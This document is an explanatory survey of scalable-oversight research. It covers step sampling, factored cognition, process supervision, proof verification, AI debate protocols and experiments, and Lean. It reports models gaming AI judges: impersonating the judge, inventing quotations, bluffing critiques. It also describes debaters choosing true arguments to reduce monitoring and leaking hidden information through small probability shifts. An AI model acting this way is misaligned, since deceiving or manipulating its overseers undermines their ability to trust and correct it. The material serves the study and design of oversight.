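Reviewers may only have time to check a sample of an argument with 1,000 steps. If they pick 50 steps at random and only one of the 1,000 is flawed, they have a 5% chance of picking it. The chance of picking at least one flawed step rises to 40% if there are ten, and to about 96% if there are 60. Random checks are therefore good at detecting careless work, which contains many flaws, but are likely to miss a single fatal mistake. To have a 95% chance of picking a single flawed step, reviewers would have to check 950. They also have to recognise the flaw when they see it. If they miss half the flaws they look at, the 5% chance falls to 2.5%. Debate is appealing partly because an opponent who knew where the flaw was could direct reviewers to it.

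### When the parts pass and the whole is wrong

Reviewers can also check every part, find nothing wrong, and still accept a false conclusion. Ought (2020) saw this in an experiment with film reviews. An expert read a Roger Ebert review and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with smaller claims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations that counted against it. Participants who hadn't read the review judged one step each, such as whether some quotations supported a smaller claim, or whether the smaller claims, if true, supported the main one. Ought accepted a main claim only if every step passed.

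Ought analysed 49 of these argument trees, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. People who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. They did better with the trees, but they disagreed widely about individual steps, and the results depended heavily on how Ought combined their judgements. With the best settings, which Ought chose after seeing the data, it accepted 10 true claims and 1 false one. With the settings it used to study its mistakes, it accepted 12 true claims and 9 false ones. By Bayes' rule, an overseer who started at 50% confidence in a claim would be 91% confident after an acceptance under the best settings, but only 58% confident under the other settings.

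Eight of those nine false acceptances happened partly because the judges failed to notice a missing premise. One false claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The smaller claims supporting it were that the review stressed the film's politics and that the reviewer was excited to see the film spread. The judges accepted that the main claim followed from these, but nothing showed that the reviewer was excited because of the politics, and the actual reason was the film's artistic treatment of history.

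Words can mean different things in different places. Another false claim was that a film was about high-school activists, supported by quotations that called them "kids" and "brats". The film reviewer meant immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but the evidence for this was scattered through the review and hard to fit into a short quotation. In the safety case, one reviewer might correctly confirm that, on one page, the successor is shown to be "reliable", meaning that it gives the same answer each time. Another could correctly confirm that, on a different page, a reliable system is shown to be able to work unsupervised, where "reliable" means that it won't do harm.

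Sometimes an argument is split in a way that hides a problem. Suppose the change lets the successor edit its own logs and also stops the copying of those logs to a separate machine. One reviewer checks the editing and finds it harmless, because the copies would reveal any tampering. Another checks the copying and finds it unnecessary, because nobody can alter the originals. No one will see the problem if the tree has a branch for each setting but none for the two together.

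Other evidence is apparent only when a passage is read as a whole. Ought quotes a paragraph describing the small humiliations of a film's heroine. The paragraph as a whole is favourable, but no single sentence reveals much about the film's quality. Indirect or ambiguous evidence of this kind contributed to six of the 12 cases in which Ought wrongly rejected a true claim. Ought expected larger trees to help, but hadn't tested them.

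OpenAI tried decomposition on much longer texts in 2021. Jeff Wu and colleagues trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise short passages of a book, then summarise the summaries, until a single summary covered the whole book. People could judge most of this work without reading the book, by comparing each summary with the text it was based on. The judges in the final test had read the books. They gave about 5% of the summaries six out of seven, roughly the average for human-written summaries, and another 15% five. The summaries usually covered the main events but often read like a list of them. These scores are out of date, since a model with a 2026 context window can take in a whole novel at once. Splitting a text is still difficult, though, because a clue in chapter two that only matters in chapter thirty will seem trivial to anyone summarising chapter two.

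### Rewarding steps or final answers

If overseers can judge steps, developers can also use those judgements in training. *Process supervision* rewards each step of a model's reasoning, while *outcome supervision* rewards only the final result. Ought treats these as two ends of a spectrum, with factored cognition at the process end because it gives people steps they can understand and supervise.

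Outcome supervision needs fewer labels, but it rewards right answers that a model reached by bad reasoning. In 2022, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared it with feedback on each reasoning step, using grade-school mathematics problems. Both methods produced about the same number of right answers, but good reasoning required feedback on steps or a model that imitated such feedback. Their best system made reasoning errors in 3.4% of its solutions with right answers, compared with 14.0% for the best earlier system.

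In 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to choose the best of many attempted solutions to competition math problems. A model trained on labels for each step chose a correct solution for 78% of the problems, compared with 72% for a model trained on labels for only the final answer. People labeled about 800,000 steps, and OpenAI published these labels as a dataset called PRM800K, which other researchers still use for comparison.

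Safety cases have no answer key, so rewarding individual steps may be the only option. But the selection effect from training on verdicts also applies to steps, where it would favour errors that nobody can see by checking one step at a time. Ought's experiment suggests that many of these errors would be missing premises.

### Checking proofs step by step

Step-by-step checking should work best on mathematical proofs, because they already consist of steps that are each supposed to follow from earlier ones. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) compared step-by-step checking with reading the whole proof at once, using 21 difficult proofs. A language model that read each proof as a whole caught eight of the ten invalid ones. The two it missed had a rigorous-looking structure but relied on false mathematical facts in areas where the model's knowledge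 was weak. An AI agent that checked each step, and had to trace the outside facts the step relied on, rejected all ten. The difference is only two proofs, in a set that the researchers selected for the purpose, but it has a plausible explanation. Someone reading quickly may assume that an unfamiliar fact is well known, which the step-by-step method doesn't allow.

Training a model to check steps requires labels, and few people can supply them for hard proofs. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) gets its labels from Lean, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. The researchers asked Claude models to prove theorems in ordinary English and to write a Lean version of each step. Lean checked the formal steps in order. The researchers labelled the English steps before the first failure correct, and the failed step and all later ones incorrect. They used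 a second model call to try to separate real mathematical errors from mistakes in the Lean code. This produced 10,634 proofs with about 152,000 labelled steps, without any human labels.

They then trained a small model, with 4 billion parameters, to label steps from the English alone. On 200 new proofs, it labelled every step correctly in 74.7% of cases, up from 48.2% before training. The same model trained on the human labels in PRM800K reached 60.3%, though it did better than the first on a test of short solutions like those in PRM800K. Training another copy only to get final answers right raised its score at solving problems from 30.0% to 47.5% but left its score at checking proofs almost unchanged at 48.3%, so at least for a model of this size, learning to solve problems didn't teach it to check proofs.

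Four large commercial models without special training scored between 71.7% (Claude Sonnet 5) and 80.3% (Claude Opus 5), with Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol in between. All four got the same 26 proofs wrong. If their errors had been independent, all four would be expected to get fewer than one proof in 200 wrong together. An overseer who asks four models instead of one may therefore gain much less than multiplying their error rates would suggest.

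Some of those 26 may be mistakes in the labels, however. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 review samples of the steps labelled as wrong, without showing it the labels. In each of the two largest categories of mathematical error, it judged 13 out of 30 steps to be sound. The researchers think that these were mostly correct steps with faulty Lean code. The 200 test proofs come from the same process as the training data, so high scores on them partly measure agreement with that process's mistakes.

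Results on proofs graded by people are weaker. Given 16 attempts at an olympiad problem, the small model picked a correct one 35.9% of the time, against 32.4% for a random pick. The version trained on PRM800K accepted about 79% of the proofs, although only 30% were correct, so its choices were little better than chance.

### Whether a judge finds the actual flaw

A judge can reject a bad argument for the wrong reason. *FaithSieve* (2026), another project on checking proofs, therefore uses two scores. The first measures how often a system correctly classifies proofs as valid or invalid. The second credits the system for rejecting an invalid proof only if it also identifies the first step that makes the proof unreliable.

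The distinction matters when an AI system can revise its work. If reviewers reject the 400-page case over a harmless paragraph, the system can rewrite that paragraph and resubmit the case with the real flaw still in it. The reviewers may then be more inclined to accept the case because the system has addressed their objection.

Outside mathematics, the steps of an argument are often less clear-cut. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) note that nobody knows whether models trained on mathematical steps will also become good at finding errors in medicine, law or language. To make this testable, they assembled five datasets, one each for medicine, science, mathematics and programming, and one that mixes law, surgery and Lojban. Experts verified the correct solutions and recorded what was wrong with the flawed ones. AI systems made some of the mistakes on their own, while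 experts, or models instructed to do so, introduced others.

In the conference version of *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested eight models from 2024 and 2025. Each model had to decide whether a solution was flawed and, if so, describe the flaw. Another AI model then compared this description with the expert's. The table gives the best result on each task. The first score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model accepts flawed solutions or rejects correct ones. The second is the share of all flawed solutions in which the model found the same flaw as the expert.

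| Material | Telling correct from flawed | Finding the flaw | Human experts finding the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 0.94 | 80% | 34% |
| Science questions | 0.80 | 69% | not tested |
| Mathematics questions | 0.87 | 87% | not tested |
| Arguments about Python programs | 0.97 | 77% | 60% |
| Python arguments with the right verdict but wrong reasons | not tested | 40% | 26% |
| Law, by sentence | 0.90 | 82% | 59% |
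| Surgery, by sentence | 0.94 | 82% | 85% |
| Lojban, by sentence | 0.90 | 87% | 87% |

The best models usually found the flaw, but they still missed it in many solutions. Because the second score covers all flawed solutions, a miss can mean either that the model accepted the solution or that it rejected it for the wrong reason. The science questions give some evidence that models reject solutions for the wrong reason. On those questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, but worse at describing what was wrong. The ability to recognize that a solution is wrong seems to be partly separate from the ability to explain why.

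The hardest task used arguments that correctly said whether a program worked but gave bad reasons. The best model identified the problem in only 40% of them. Recchia and colleagues concluded from common failures that flaws are easier to find when the final answer is also wrong. This is a problem for an overseer who must judge the reasons without an independent way to check the conclusion. But human experts scored only 26%, so some of these arguments may not have one clear flaw that people would agree on. Some of the human scores are also weak baselines, since the 34% for medicine comes from a single clinician. Models from 2026 would probably do better on all of these tasks.

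### Whether debate needs decomposition

In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a weaker judge decides between them. In a comment, Shah bases the case for debate on the weak version of the decomposition hypothesis, in which a tree of checkable steps exists for the right answer and the debaters are capable enough to find it. Demski argues in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* that debate might work even if many questions have no such tree.

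Demski starts from a conjecture by the researcher Stuart Armstrong that if an outcome would badly violate someone's values, it is always possible to explain to them why it is bad. Demski calls such an explanation a *defeater*. He can't simply train an AI system to produce defeaters, because it would learn to argue convincingly against anything. So he also assumes that every bad argument, including a bad defeater, has a defeater.

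In Demski's version of debate, the judge scores each reply as it arrives. A reply that seems to defeat the previous argument earns one point, and the other side loses two. Conceding loses no points. Suppose someone asks how to spend $100. One system suggests a kitten, and the other objects that the person may have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets. The first system answers that a friend would take the kitten. The objector gained one point and then lost two, so it would have done better to concede. If false objections usually get a true reply, a system does best to object only when it is right. The judge only has to decide whether each reply defeats the argument before it, and never has to break the original question into parts.

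Shah and Demski debated this in the comments. Shah had claimed that Demski's assumptions imply the weak version of decomposition after all, but he conceded that they don't seem to. Demski conceded that his scoring rule has an advantage only under rather strange assumptions, under which debate looks doomed anyway. Their main worry was that true arguments may also have convincing defeaters. If every argument has one, the game can't distinguish honest players from dishonest ones. Demski still hopes that honest defeaters are easier to find during training. He roughly estimates that, for this to work, lying would have to be more than twice as hard as telling the truth.

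His assumption is also hard to reconcile with obfuscated arguments, whose fatal flaw neither side can feasibly locate. But Ought's film experiment gives it some support. The second expert could answer only with quotations from the review, and no quotation could show that evidence was missing. Ought suggested letting these experts write explanations as well. For the film banned in China, one sentence would probably have been enough. The expert could have written that the reviewer was pleased about the film's art and that nothing quoted shows pleasure about its politics.

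## Using an opponent to find the flaw

An expert who names the missing premise spares the judge from searching for it, which saves a lot of work when the argument is large. Suppose an argument is a tree with ten branches at every node and a million claims at the ends of the branches, one of them false. A judge who checks one of these end claims at random has a one in a million chance of picking the false one. An opponent who knows where it is can lead the judge to it in six steps, because 10⁶ is a million. The opponent points to the bad claim among the ten that support the conclusion, then to the bad one among the ten that support that claim, and so on until the judge has a single end claim to check.

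If the argument is sound, the opponent still has to choose a path through it, and the reviewer finds a true claim at the end. That claim is good evidence for the 999,999 he never read only if the opponent was trying to win and would have found a false claim if there had been one. Developers can train AI systems to try to win. Most of the theory of debate is about the harder question of whether they can find the flaw.

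### What perfect debaters can prove

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems to debate each other. Two systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. In one example, someone asks where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate follows a single line of argument instead of covering every advantage of both places, and a debater who abandons that line loses. Irving and colleagues hope that debate rewards honesty because lying is harder than refuting a lie, but they say only experiments can show whether this is true.

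"AI safety via debate" supports this idea with a theorem. A judge who can only check one system's justification can handle problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check. If the same judge hears a debate between two perfect players, he can handle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

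For example, suppose Alice claims there are 78,499 primes below a million, when there are actually 78,498. She then has to say how many are in each half of the range. The true figures are 41,538 and 36,960, and hers have to add up to one more, so at least one of them is wrong. Bob says which, and Alice has to split that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds, they are arguing about a single number. The judge can settle the dispute by checking Alice's addition and testing whether that number is prime, without counting the primes himself.

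However, Bob has to know the correct count for each range. The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge is an algorithm that never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and don't expect real machine learning systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

The judge in this theorem may still have a long transcript to read. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how much of it he needs. They proved that any problem that debate can decide has a debate in which the number of bits the judge reads grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. (Strictly, the class is PSPACE/poly, which also allows a fixed piece of advice for each problem size.)

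Their method is a kind of cross-examination. Alice writes down the result of every step of a computation, and Bob either accepts them all or names one that doesn't follow. Suppose the computation has about a million steps (2²⁰), each a simple logical operation on two earlier results. The judge reads 20 bits to learn which step Bob named and three more to see its result and two inputs, for a total of 23. He would need 24 for a computation twice as long.

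The proof again relies on debaters with unlimited computing power, and on a judge who knows what each step should do and never misreads one. Reading 23 bits could take a long time in a safety case, because a single bit might be the answer to whether an experiment supports a claim, and a careful reviewer could spend days on that question.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Suppose a conclusion rests on 1,000 necessary subclaims, and one is false, but neither debater knows which. The honest debater has separate evidence that the conclusion is wrong, but she can only say that each subclaim has a 0.1% chance of being the false one. When the judge picks one to check, it is true 999 times out of 1,000.

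Now suppose another argument has 1,000 subclaims, all of them true. A dishonest opponent can make the same claim as the honest debater in the first case, that there is a flaw somewhere but he can't tell where. The judge checks one subclaim and finds it true. If he accepts arguments that pass this check, the false conclusion in the first case wins 99.9% of the time. If he rejects every argument whose opponent alleges a hidden flaw, no long argument can win.

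Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, call these obfuscated arguments and describe how to make them. To defend a false claim F, a debater picks some statement A that neither side can settle and that is about 50% likely to be true. She then asserts both A and "if A, then F". In formal logic, an "if" statement counts as true whenever its first half is false, so exactly one of her two assertions is false, and nobody knows which. She can split each assertion in a similar way, using a new unsettled statement each time. Every split turns a false claim into one true claim and one false one, and a true claim into two true ones, so after ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, exactly one of which is false.

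Barnes and Christiano found the problem while testing debate with people as both debaters and judges. The physics questions covered topics such as icebergs and a ball on a string. Judges had to pass a test of critical reasoning and get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that they would need the debate. At first, dishonest debaters won by dodging questions or by using a vague word and deciding later what it meant. Barnes and Christiano stopped the dodging with a stricter format and introduced cross-examination to counter vague words. In cross-examination, a debater's teammate who has seen only the earlier part of the debate has to explain what the debater's statement meant.

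The researchers found no fix for obfuscated arguments. As far as they could tell, a debater could construct one for every physics question they studied. The honest arguments were also long and easy to overturn. In partly expanded honest trees with around 30 nodes each, the largest disagreement about any end claim was between probabilities of roughly 100% and 96%, so a judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side. The researchers demonstrated the problem but did not measure a success rate, and they had not systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws.

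Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge should trust an argument only if a random search would find its flaws. The argument must therefore be either small enough to search or robust, meaning that it fails only if many of its parts are wrong. They also say that if the debaters have limited computing power, the theorem covers only MA instead of PSPACE. MA is roughly the class of problems whose answers have proofs short enough for a debater to write out and an efficient judge to check. For these problems, the debaters could write out their proofs for a checker to read, without any debate.

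### Protocols for debaters with limited computing power

In 2023, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed *doubly-efficient debate*, which works when both sides agree in advance on a step-by-step procedure for reaching the answer. The procedure can call on human judgement at some steps. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, set out a version in which those judgements can vary, as people's do:

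1. Alice states the probability that the next step comes out as "yes".
2. The two debaters together generate a random number that neither controls. This number and Alice's probability determine the result that goes on the record.
3. Bob can stop the debate at any step and say that Alice's probability is wrong.
4. If he does, the judge repeats that single step many times and compares the average with what Alice said. If she was too far off, she loses. Otherwise Bob loses.
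5. If Bob never stops the debate, the result of the last step is the answer.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proved that an honest Alice with ordinary computing power can win at least two thirds of the time when she is right, whatever her opponent Bob does. Obfuscation doesn't help a dishonest Alice, because Bob can run the procedure himself and see where she departed from it.

The proof assumes that if every human judgement in the procedure shifts slightly, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most K times as much. The number of times the judge has to repeat the disputed step depends on K rather than directly on the length of the procedure. The formula gives about 20 million repetitions even when K is 1, but constants in such proofs are usually much larger than they need to be, so this figure is a poor guide to how many a practical version would need. The need for an agreed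 procedure is a more serious restriction, because a physicist who recognises the right answer from experience may not have one.

The same three researchers proposed *prover-estimator debate* in 2025 for arguments in which a debater chooses how to split the question. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true, without having to find the false one. Alice then has to say which estimate is wrong and whether it is too high or too low. They repeat this on smaller claims until the judge can rule on one, and Alice scores if the ruling supports her.

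In the case with 1,000 subclaims, Bob can give each a 99.9% probability of being true. Alice doesn't know which one is false either, so she can't improve on his estimates and gains nothing from the obfuscation.

This works only if the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in Bob's estimates barely change the probability of the conclusion. An argument that needs 1,000 independent subclaims to be true is not stable. If each subclaim is 99.9% likely to be true, there is a 37% chance that all of them are, but if each is 99.99% likely, the chance is 90%. A judge can't expect anyone to reliably tell 99.9% from 99.99%.

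*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) identifies two further limits. The guarantee holds only on average over many questions, so the judge could still be wrong about a particular one. Bob is also guaranteed a winning reply to each dishonest strategy Alice might adopt, but that reply can be complicated and depend on her strategy, which makes it harder to train for.

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol that removes both limits for the same stable arguments. Alice again splits her claim into subclaims. Bob then either challenges one or shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses.

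Suppose Alice makes a claim that is true if most of the 99 published papers on a subject are correct and support it. She says 66 of them do. If her claim is false, at most 49 do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66, and Bob has a 26% chance of finding one of these by checking a paper at random. If she says only 50 do, a single error would overturn the claim, and Bob might have to check all 50 papers to find it. The rules let him object to this argument as too sensitive.

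Li and colleagues measure sensitivity with ρ, a number from complexity theory called fractional block sensitivity. Bob's chance of picking a false subclaim is always at least 1/ρ, and ρ is about 4 for the argument with 66 papers. If the subclaims need splitting again, for three levels in total, his chance of ending at a false claim is at least 1 in 4³, or 1 in 64. The judge would then need about 190 debates for a 95% chance of exposing a false claim. That is a lot, but far fewer than the 970,299 end claims in a tree with 99 branches at each of three levels.

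They prove that honesty is the best strategy for each debater on every individual question, whatever the other does. They assume that everyone accepts the rule for combining subclaims, that people can tell whether a split is valid, and that human judgement on the final claim is correct, though some later guarantees allow for human error. They also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can use human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers.

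For an argument with 1,000 necessary subclaims, ρ is 1,000. Bob objects, and Alice loses whether or not her conclusion is true. The protocol therefore deals with obfuscated arguments by rejecting every argument with this structure. Li and colleagues find this natural, since they think people should be suspicious of an argument that depends on fuzzy judgements and fails if it contains a single mistake. That seems right for a survey of published papers, but mathematicians rely on long proofs that a single mistake would also invalidate.

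Getting rid of the opponent wouldn't help. Barnes and Christiano think that iterated amplification, in which a model answers subquestions and a person combines the answers, has the same problem. The equivalent of an obfuscated argument is a set of subquestions that includes some the model doesn't know how to answer. A person can't always tell such a set from a good one without working through the whole tree of subquestions. Each of the three protocols identifies a kind of argument for which this problem doesn't arise, but none solves it for decomposition in general.

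### Winning with true statements for another purpose

Even a debate that reaches the right verdict can have side effects. An honest debater usually has several ways to win, and can choose among them for reasons unrelated to the question. Suppose two sound arguments show that a change in training is safe, and one of them also makes the company's monitoring software look unnecessary. A system that aims to reduce monitoring can choose that argument without telling any lies, and the team will still be correct to approve the change.

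Holland and colleagues analyse this possibility mathematically in doubly-efficient debate. Alice's probabilities only have to be close to the truth, because Bob can't win by challenging a tiny error. If the true figure is 50%, she can say 50.1% or 49.9%. Suppose she raises all her figures slightly when some hidden fact is true and lowers them slightly when it is false. Each result on the record then reveals a little information about that fact. The amount per round is tiny because it grows with the square of the shift, but the total grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

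The paper suggests checking whether Alice's errors lean the same way over many rounds. This makes the trick harder but doesn't rule it out, and it gives the judge more work. The result measures how much a transcript reveals about the hidden fact, but it doesn't show that a reader would notice the information or be influenced by it.

### When the judge lacks information

To test whether an opponent helps, researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to believe it.

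In many early experiments, the debaters could see information that the judge couldn't. Irving and colleagues used an image classifier as the judge and showed it only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It identified the digit correctly 88.9% of the time when debaters chose the pixels, up from 59.4%. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy when human debaters could quote from a story that the judge hadn't read. Akbir Khan and colleagues found the same in 2024 with AI debaters. But when Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran experiments that year in which weaker AI judges could see all the material, debate didn't consistently beat having the judge answer alone. Some of the earlier success evidently came from debaters revealing information that the judge couldn't see.

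In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a large trial with judges who lacked information. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about developments such as supersonic aircraft and nuclear fusion. In one pair, the first statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the second was that it only funded research into them and gave up. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one statement, with three turns each and at most 100 words per turn. The human judges were non-experts recruited online. Each chose a statement, read one debate and chose again, without looking anything up. In the consultancy group, a single copy argued for a statement that might be true or false, and the judge could ask it questions.

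Of the 92 people in the main debate group, 41.3% were right before the debate and 57.6% after it. Nineteen switched from the false statement to the true one, and four switched the other way. In the consultancy group of 80, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Average confidence on a 100-point scale rose more in the consultancy group, from 57 to 73, than in the debate group, where it rose from 58 to 68.

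The improvement within the debate group is statistically significant, but that group started below chance and had more room to improve. Its final score is only nine points above the consultancy group's, a gap that chance alone would produce about a quarter of the time. With 92 people, 57.6% correct is also not clearly better than guessing. People who started with the wrong general belief about the topic improved most, from 20.0% to 44.4%, but were still wrong more than half the time.

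Combining judges' answers helped more. Carro and colleagues grouped people who had read the same debate into threes after the fact and took each group's majority vote. The groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. In a separate experiment, discussing the debate with each other before giving a final answer did not improve people's accuracy.

The AI judges began with much more knowledge. These are their results when they received no instructions about what to believe:

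| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Among these AI judges, only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma are statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4 also got worse under consultancy, falling from 84.4% to 76.6%. Every AI judge in the table except Gemma finished more than 20 points ahead of the humans, so the title's contrast between humans and AI models is easy to misread.

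Carro and colleagues also assigned AI judges a true or false general belief about the topic, to imitate people with prior opinions. Given a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2%. They told the judges to answer from the assigned point of view but to change their minds for strong reasons, so a judge that didn't change its mind may have been following instructions.

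Their explanation is that debate helps most when it supplies facts the judge doesn't have. The human judges lacked those facts, while the AI judges had probably learned most of them in training. None of the questions needed long reasoning, and domain experts hadn't verified the statements. The trial therefore gives little indication of whether debate helps reviewers who have all the evidence but can't follow it.

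### When the judge lacks skill

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested judges in that position on 976 programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver has to work out a rule that transforms coloured grids. A stronger model proposed an answer and argued for it. In the debates, a second copy of that model acted as critic and could agree or disagree. The judge was a weaker model that saw the whole problem and answer and had to say whether the answer was right. The baseline was consultancy with the same proposer, which always argued for its own answer.

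The judges' scores are macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones. The last column shows how often the judge had worked through the problem itself when it reached a correct verdict, with the figure for consultancy first and the figure for debate second.

| Proposer and judge | Task | Solved alone (proposer, judge) | Change in score from consultancy to debate | Judge checked for itself |
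|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 74%, 65% | +14.0 points | 99%, then 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63%, 13% | +14.0 points | 88%, then 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61%, 29% | +15.7 points | 100%, then 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 68%, 59% | +1.4 points | 82%, then 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65%, 52% | −0.2 points | 67%, then 53% |

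Debate reduced the first three judges' false acceptance rates by 7 to 10 percentage points without making them reject many more correct answers. It made no real difference to the other two judges. On the programming problems, for example, a critic could show the judge an input on which the program failed, and the judge could try it. Adding a second consultant instead of a critic did not produce the same gain on these problems.

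Elasky and colleagues think debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic says. In the two pairs where debate failed, the critic was no better than the unaided judge, and the judge often just summarised the critic's opinion. The researchers came up with this explanation after seeing the results from only five pairs, and the two conditions always held or failed together. The size of the gain also depends on how the prompt is worded. With simpler instructions, the first pair gained 7.3 points instead of 14.0.

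Nearly all of the debate's effect came from the critic's first message. Removing the later exchanges changed only 1% to 6% of verdicts in the three successful pairs. This agrees with earlier studies of AI critique without a full debate. William Saunders and colleagues in 2022 and Nat McAleese and colleagues in 2024 found that written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes reported problems that didn't exist.

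In the successful pairs, the judge's accuracy was within three points of the critic's. That is a good result when the critic is not misleading. But no one had trained these critics to win, and a judge that follows a good critic so closely may also follow a misleading one.

### When debaters learn to win

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained both sides of the debate. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge's verdicts serve as the reward. The researchers trained a model of roughly Gemini 2.5 Flash's class on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The judge saw each problem and the full solution but could solve only about two thirds of the problems itself, so it was limited by skill rather than by missing information.

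In the baseline, the model wrote a solution, the judge voted on it eight times, and the model's reward was the share of votes in its favour. In debate, the same model also played a critic that wrote a short attack on the solution and received the remaining share as its reward. The researchers used the correct answers to measure progress but never to reward the debaters.

Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It declared problems faulty and wrote comments in its solutions as if it were the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions impersonated the judge in this way. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% in the baseline, and did not fall afterward. A model trained directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and that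 model.

Two percentage points is a small gain, but the steadiness matters more because, without an answer key, a developer can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so doesn't know when to stop training.

The critic learned to fool the judge too. In early runs with no limit on length, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured longer critiques. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by penalising critiques over a limit of between 50 and 150 words. They think that without a restriction like this, training by debate will usually produce critics that exploit the judge. L. Wells and colleagues saw this in a similar experiment in 2026, in which accuracy rose but the critic won with spurious objections. However, a word limit may prevent the critic from explaining a subtle error that takes more than 150 words to describe.

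Some critics had instructions to confirm correct solutions and object only to real flaws, while others had instructions to attack as strongly as possible. After training, both groups did the same nitpicking.

The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its responses to 50 words. The critic then bluffed, invented quotations from the solution and wrote in capital letters, and the judge often accepted its claims. Letting the first player reply to the critique kept the judge accurate for longer, although that player also began to use capitals and accusations. A reply had made no difference with the standard judge, as in the trials by Elasky and colleagues.

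All this concerns mathematics problems with a single final answer, and the judge decided only whether that answer was right. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive but unsound arguments to be much harder to detect where there is no such answer.

In a last experiment, they gave the critic the best possible incentive by using the correct answers to reward it for leading the judge to the right verdict, whether by defending a solution or attacking it. The critic improved only slowly, but when they rewarded the same model for giving the verdict itself, it learned to judge solutions accurately. So the model could learn to tell which solutions were right, but it had much more trouble getting a weaker judge to agree.

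## Machine-checked proofs that no human can read

The trained critics at Google DeepMind persuaded a weak judge with invented quotations and capital letters. Neither would affect a *proof assistant* such as Lean, the program that supplied the labels for LeanPRM, because it only checks each step of a formal proof against fixed rules. In 2026, AI systems began producing Lean proofs far too long for anyone to read, so an overseer has to decide how much to rely on Lean's acceptance of them.

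### What a proof assistant certifies

Lean has two layers. The large outer layer lets an author write in shorthand, for example by telling the software to simplify an equation instead of spelling out each move. This layer then expands the shorthand into a minimal language that leaves no step out. The inner layer, the *kernel*, is a small program that only checks whether each step in the minimal language is allowed. A fault in the outer layer should do little harm, because the kernel will reject any bad step that results. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* compares the kernel to an auditor, who can tell whether the accounts add up without knowing the business.

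Mathematicians had already found that careful reading could not always settle whether a proof was correct. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson offered a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no way of stacking equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. According to Xataka, twelve referees spent four years on the proof and were 99% sure it was right. Hales then started a project, which ran from 2003 to 2014, to check the proof by computer.

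If the kernel works correctly and accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the listed axioms. People still have to check that the statement means what they think it means. In Lean, subtracting one natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on) from another always gives a natural number, so 3 − 5 equals 0. An author who forgets this can prove a statement that looks like ordinary algebra but means something different.

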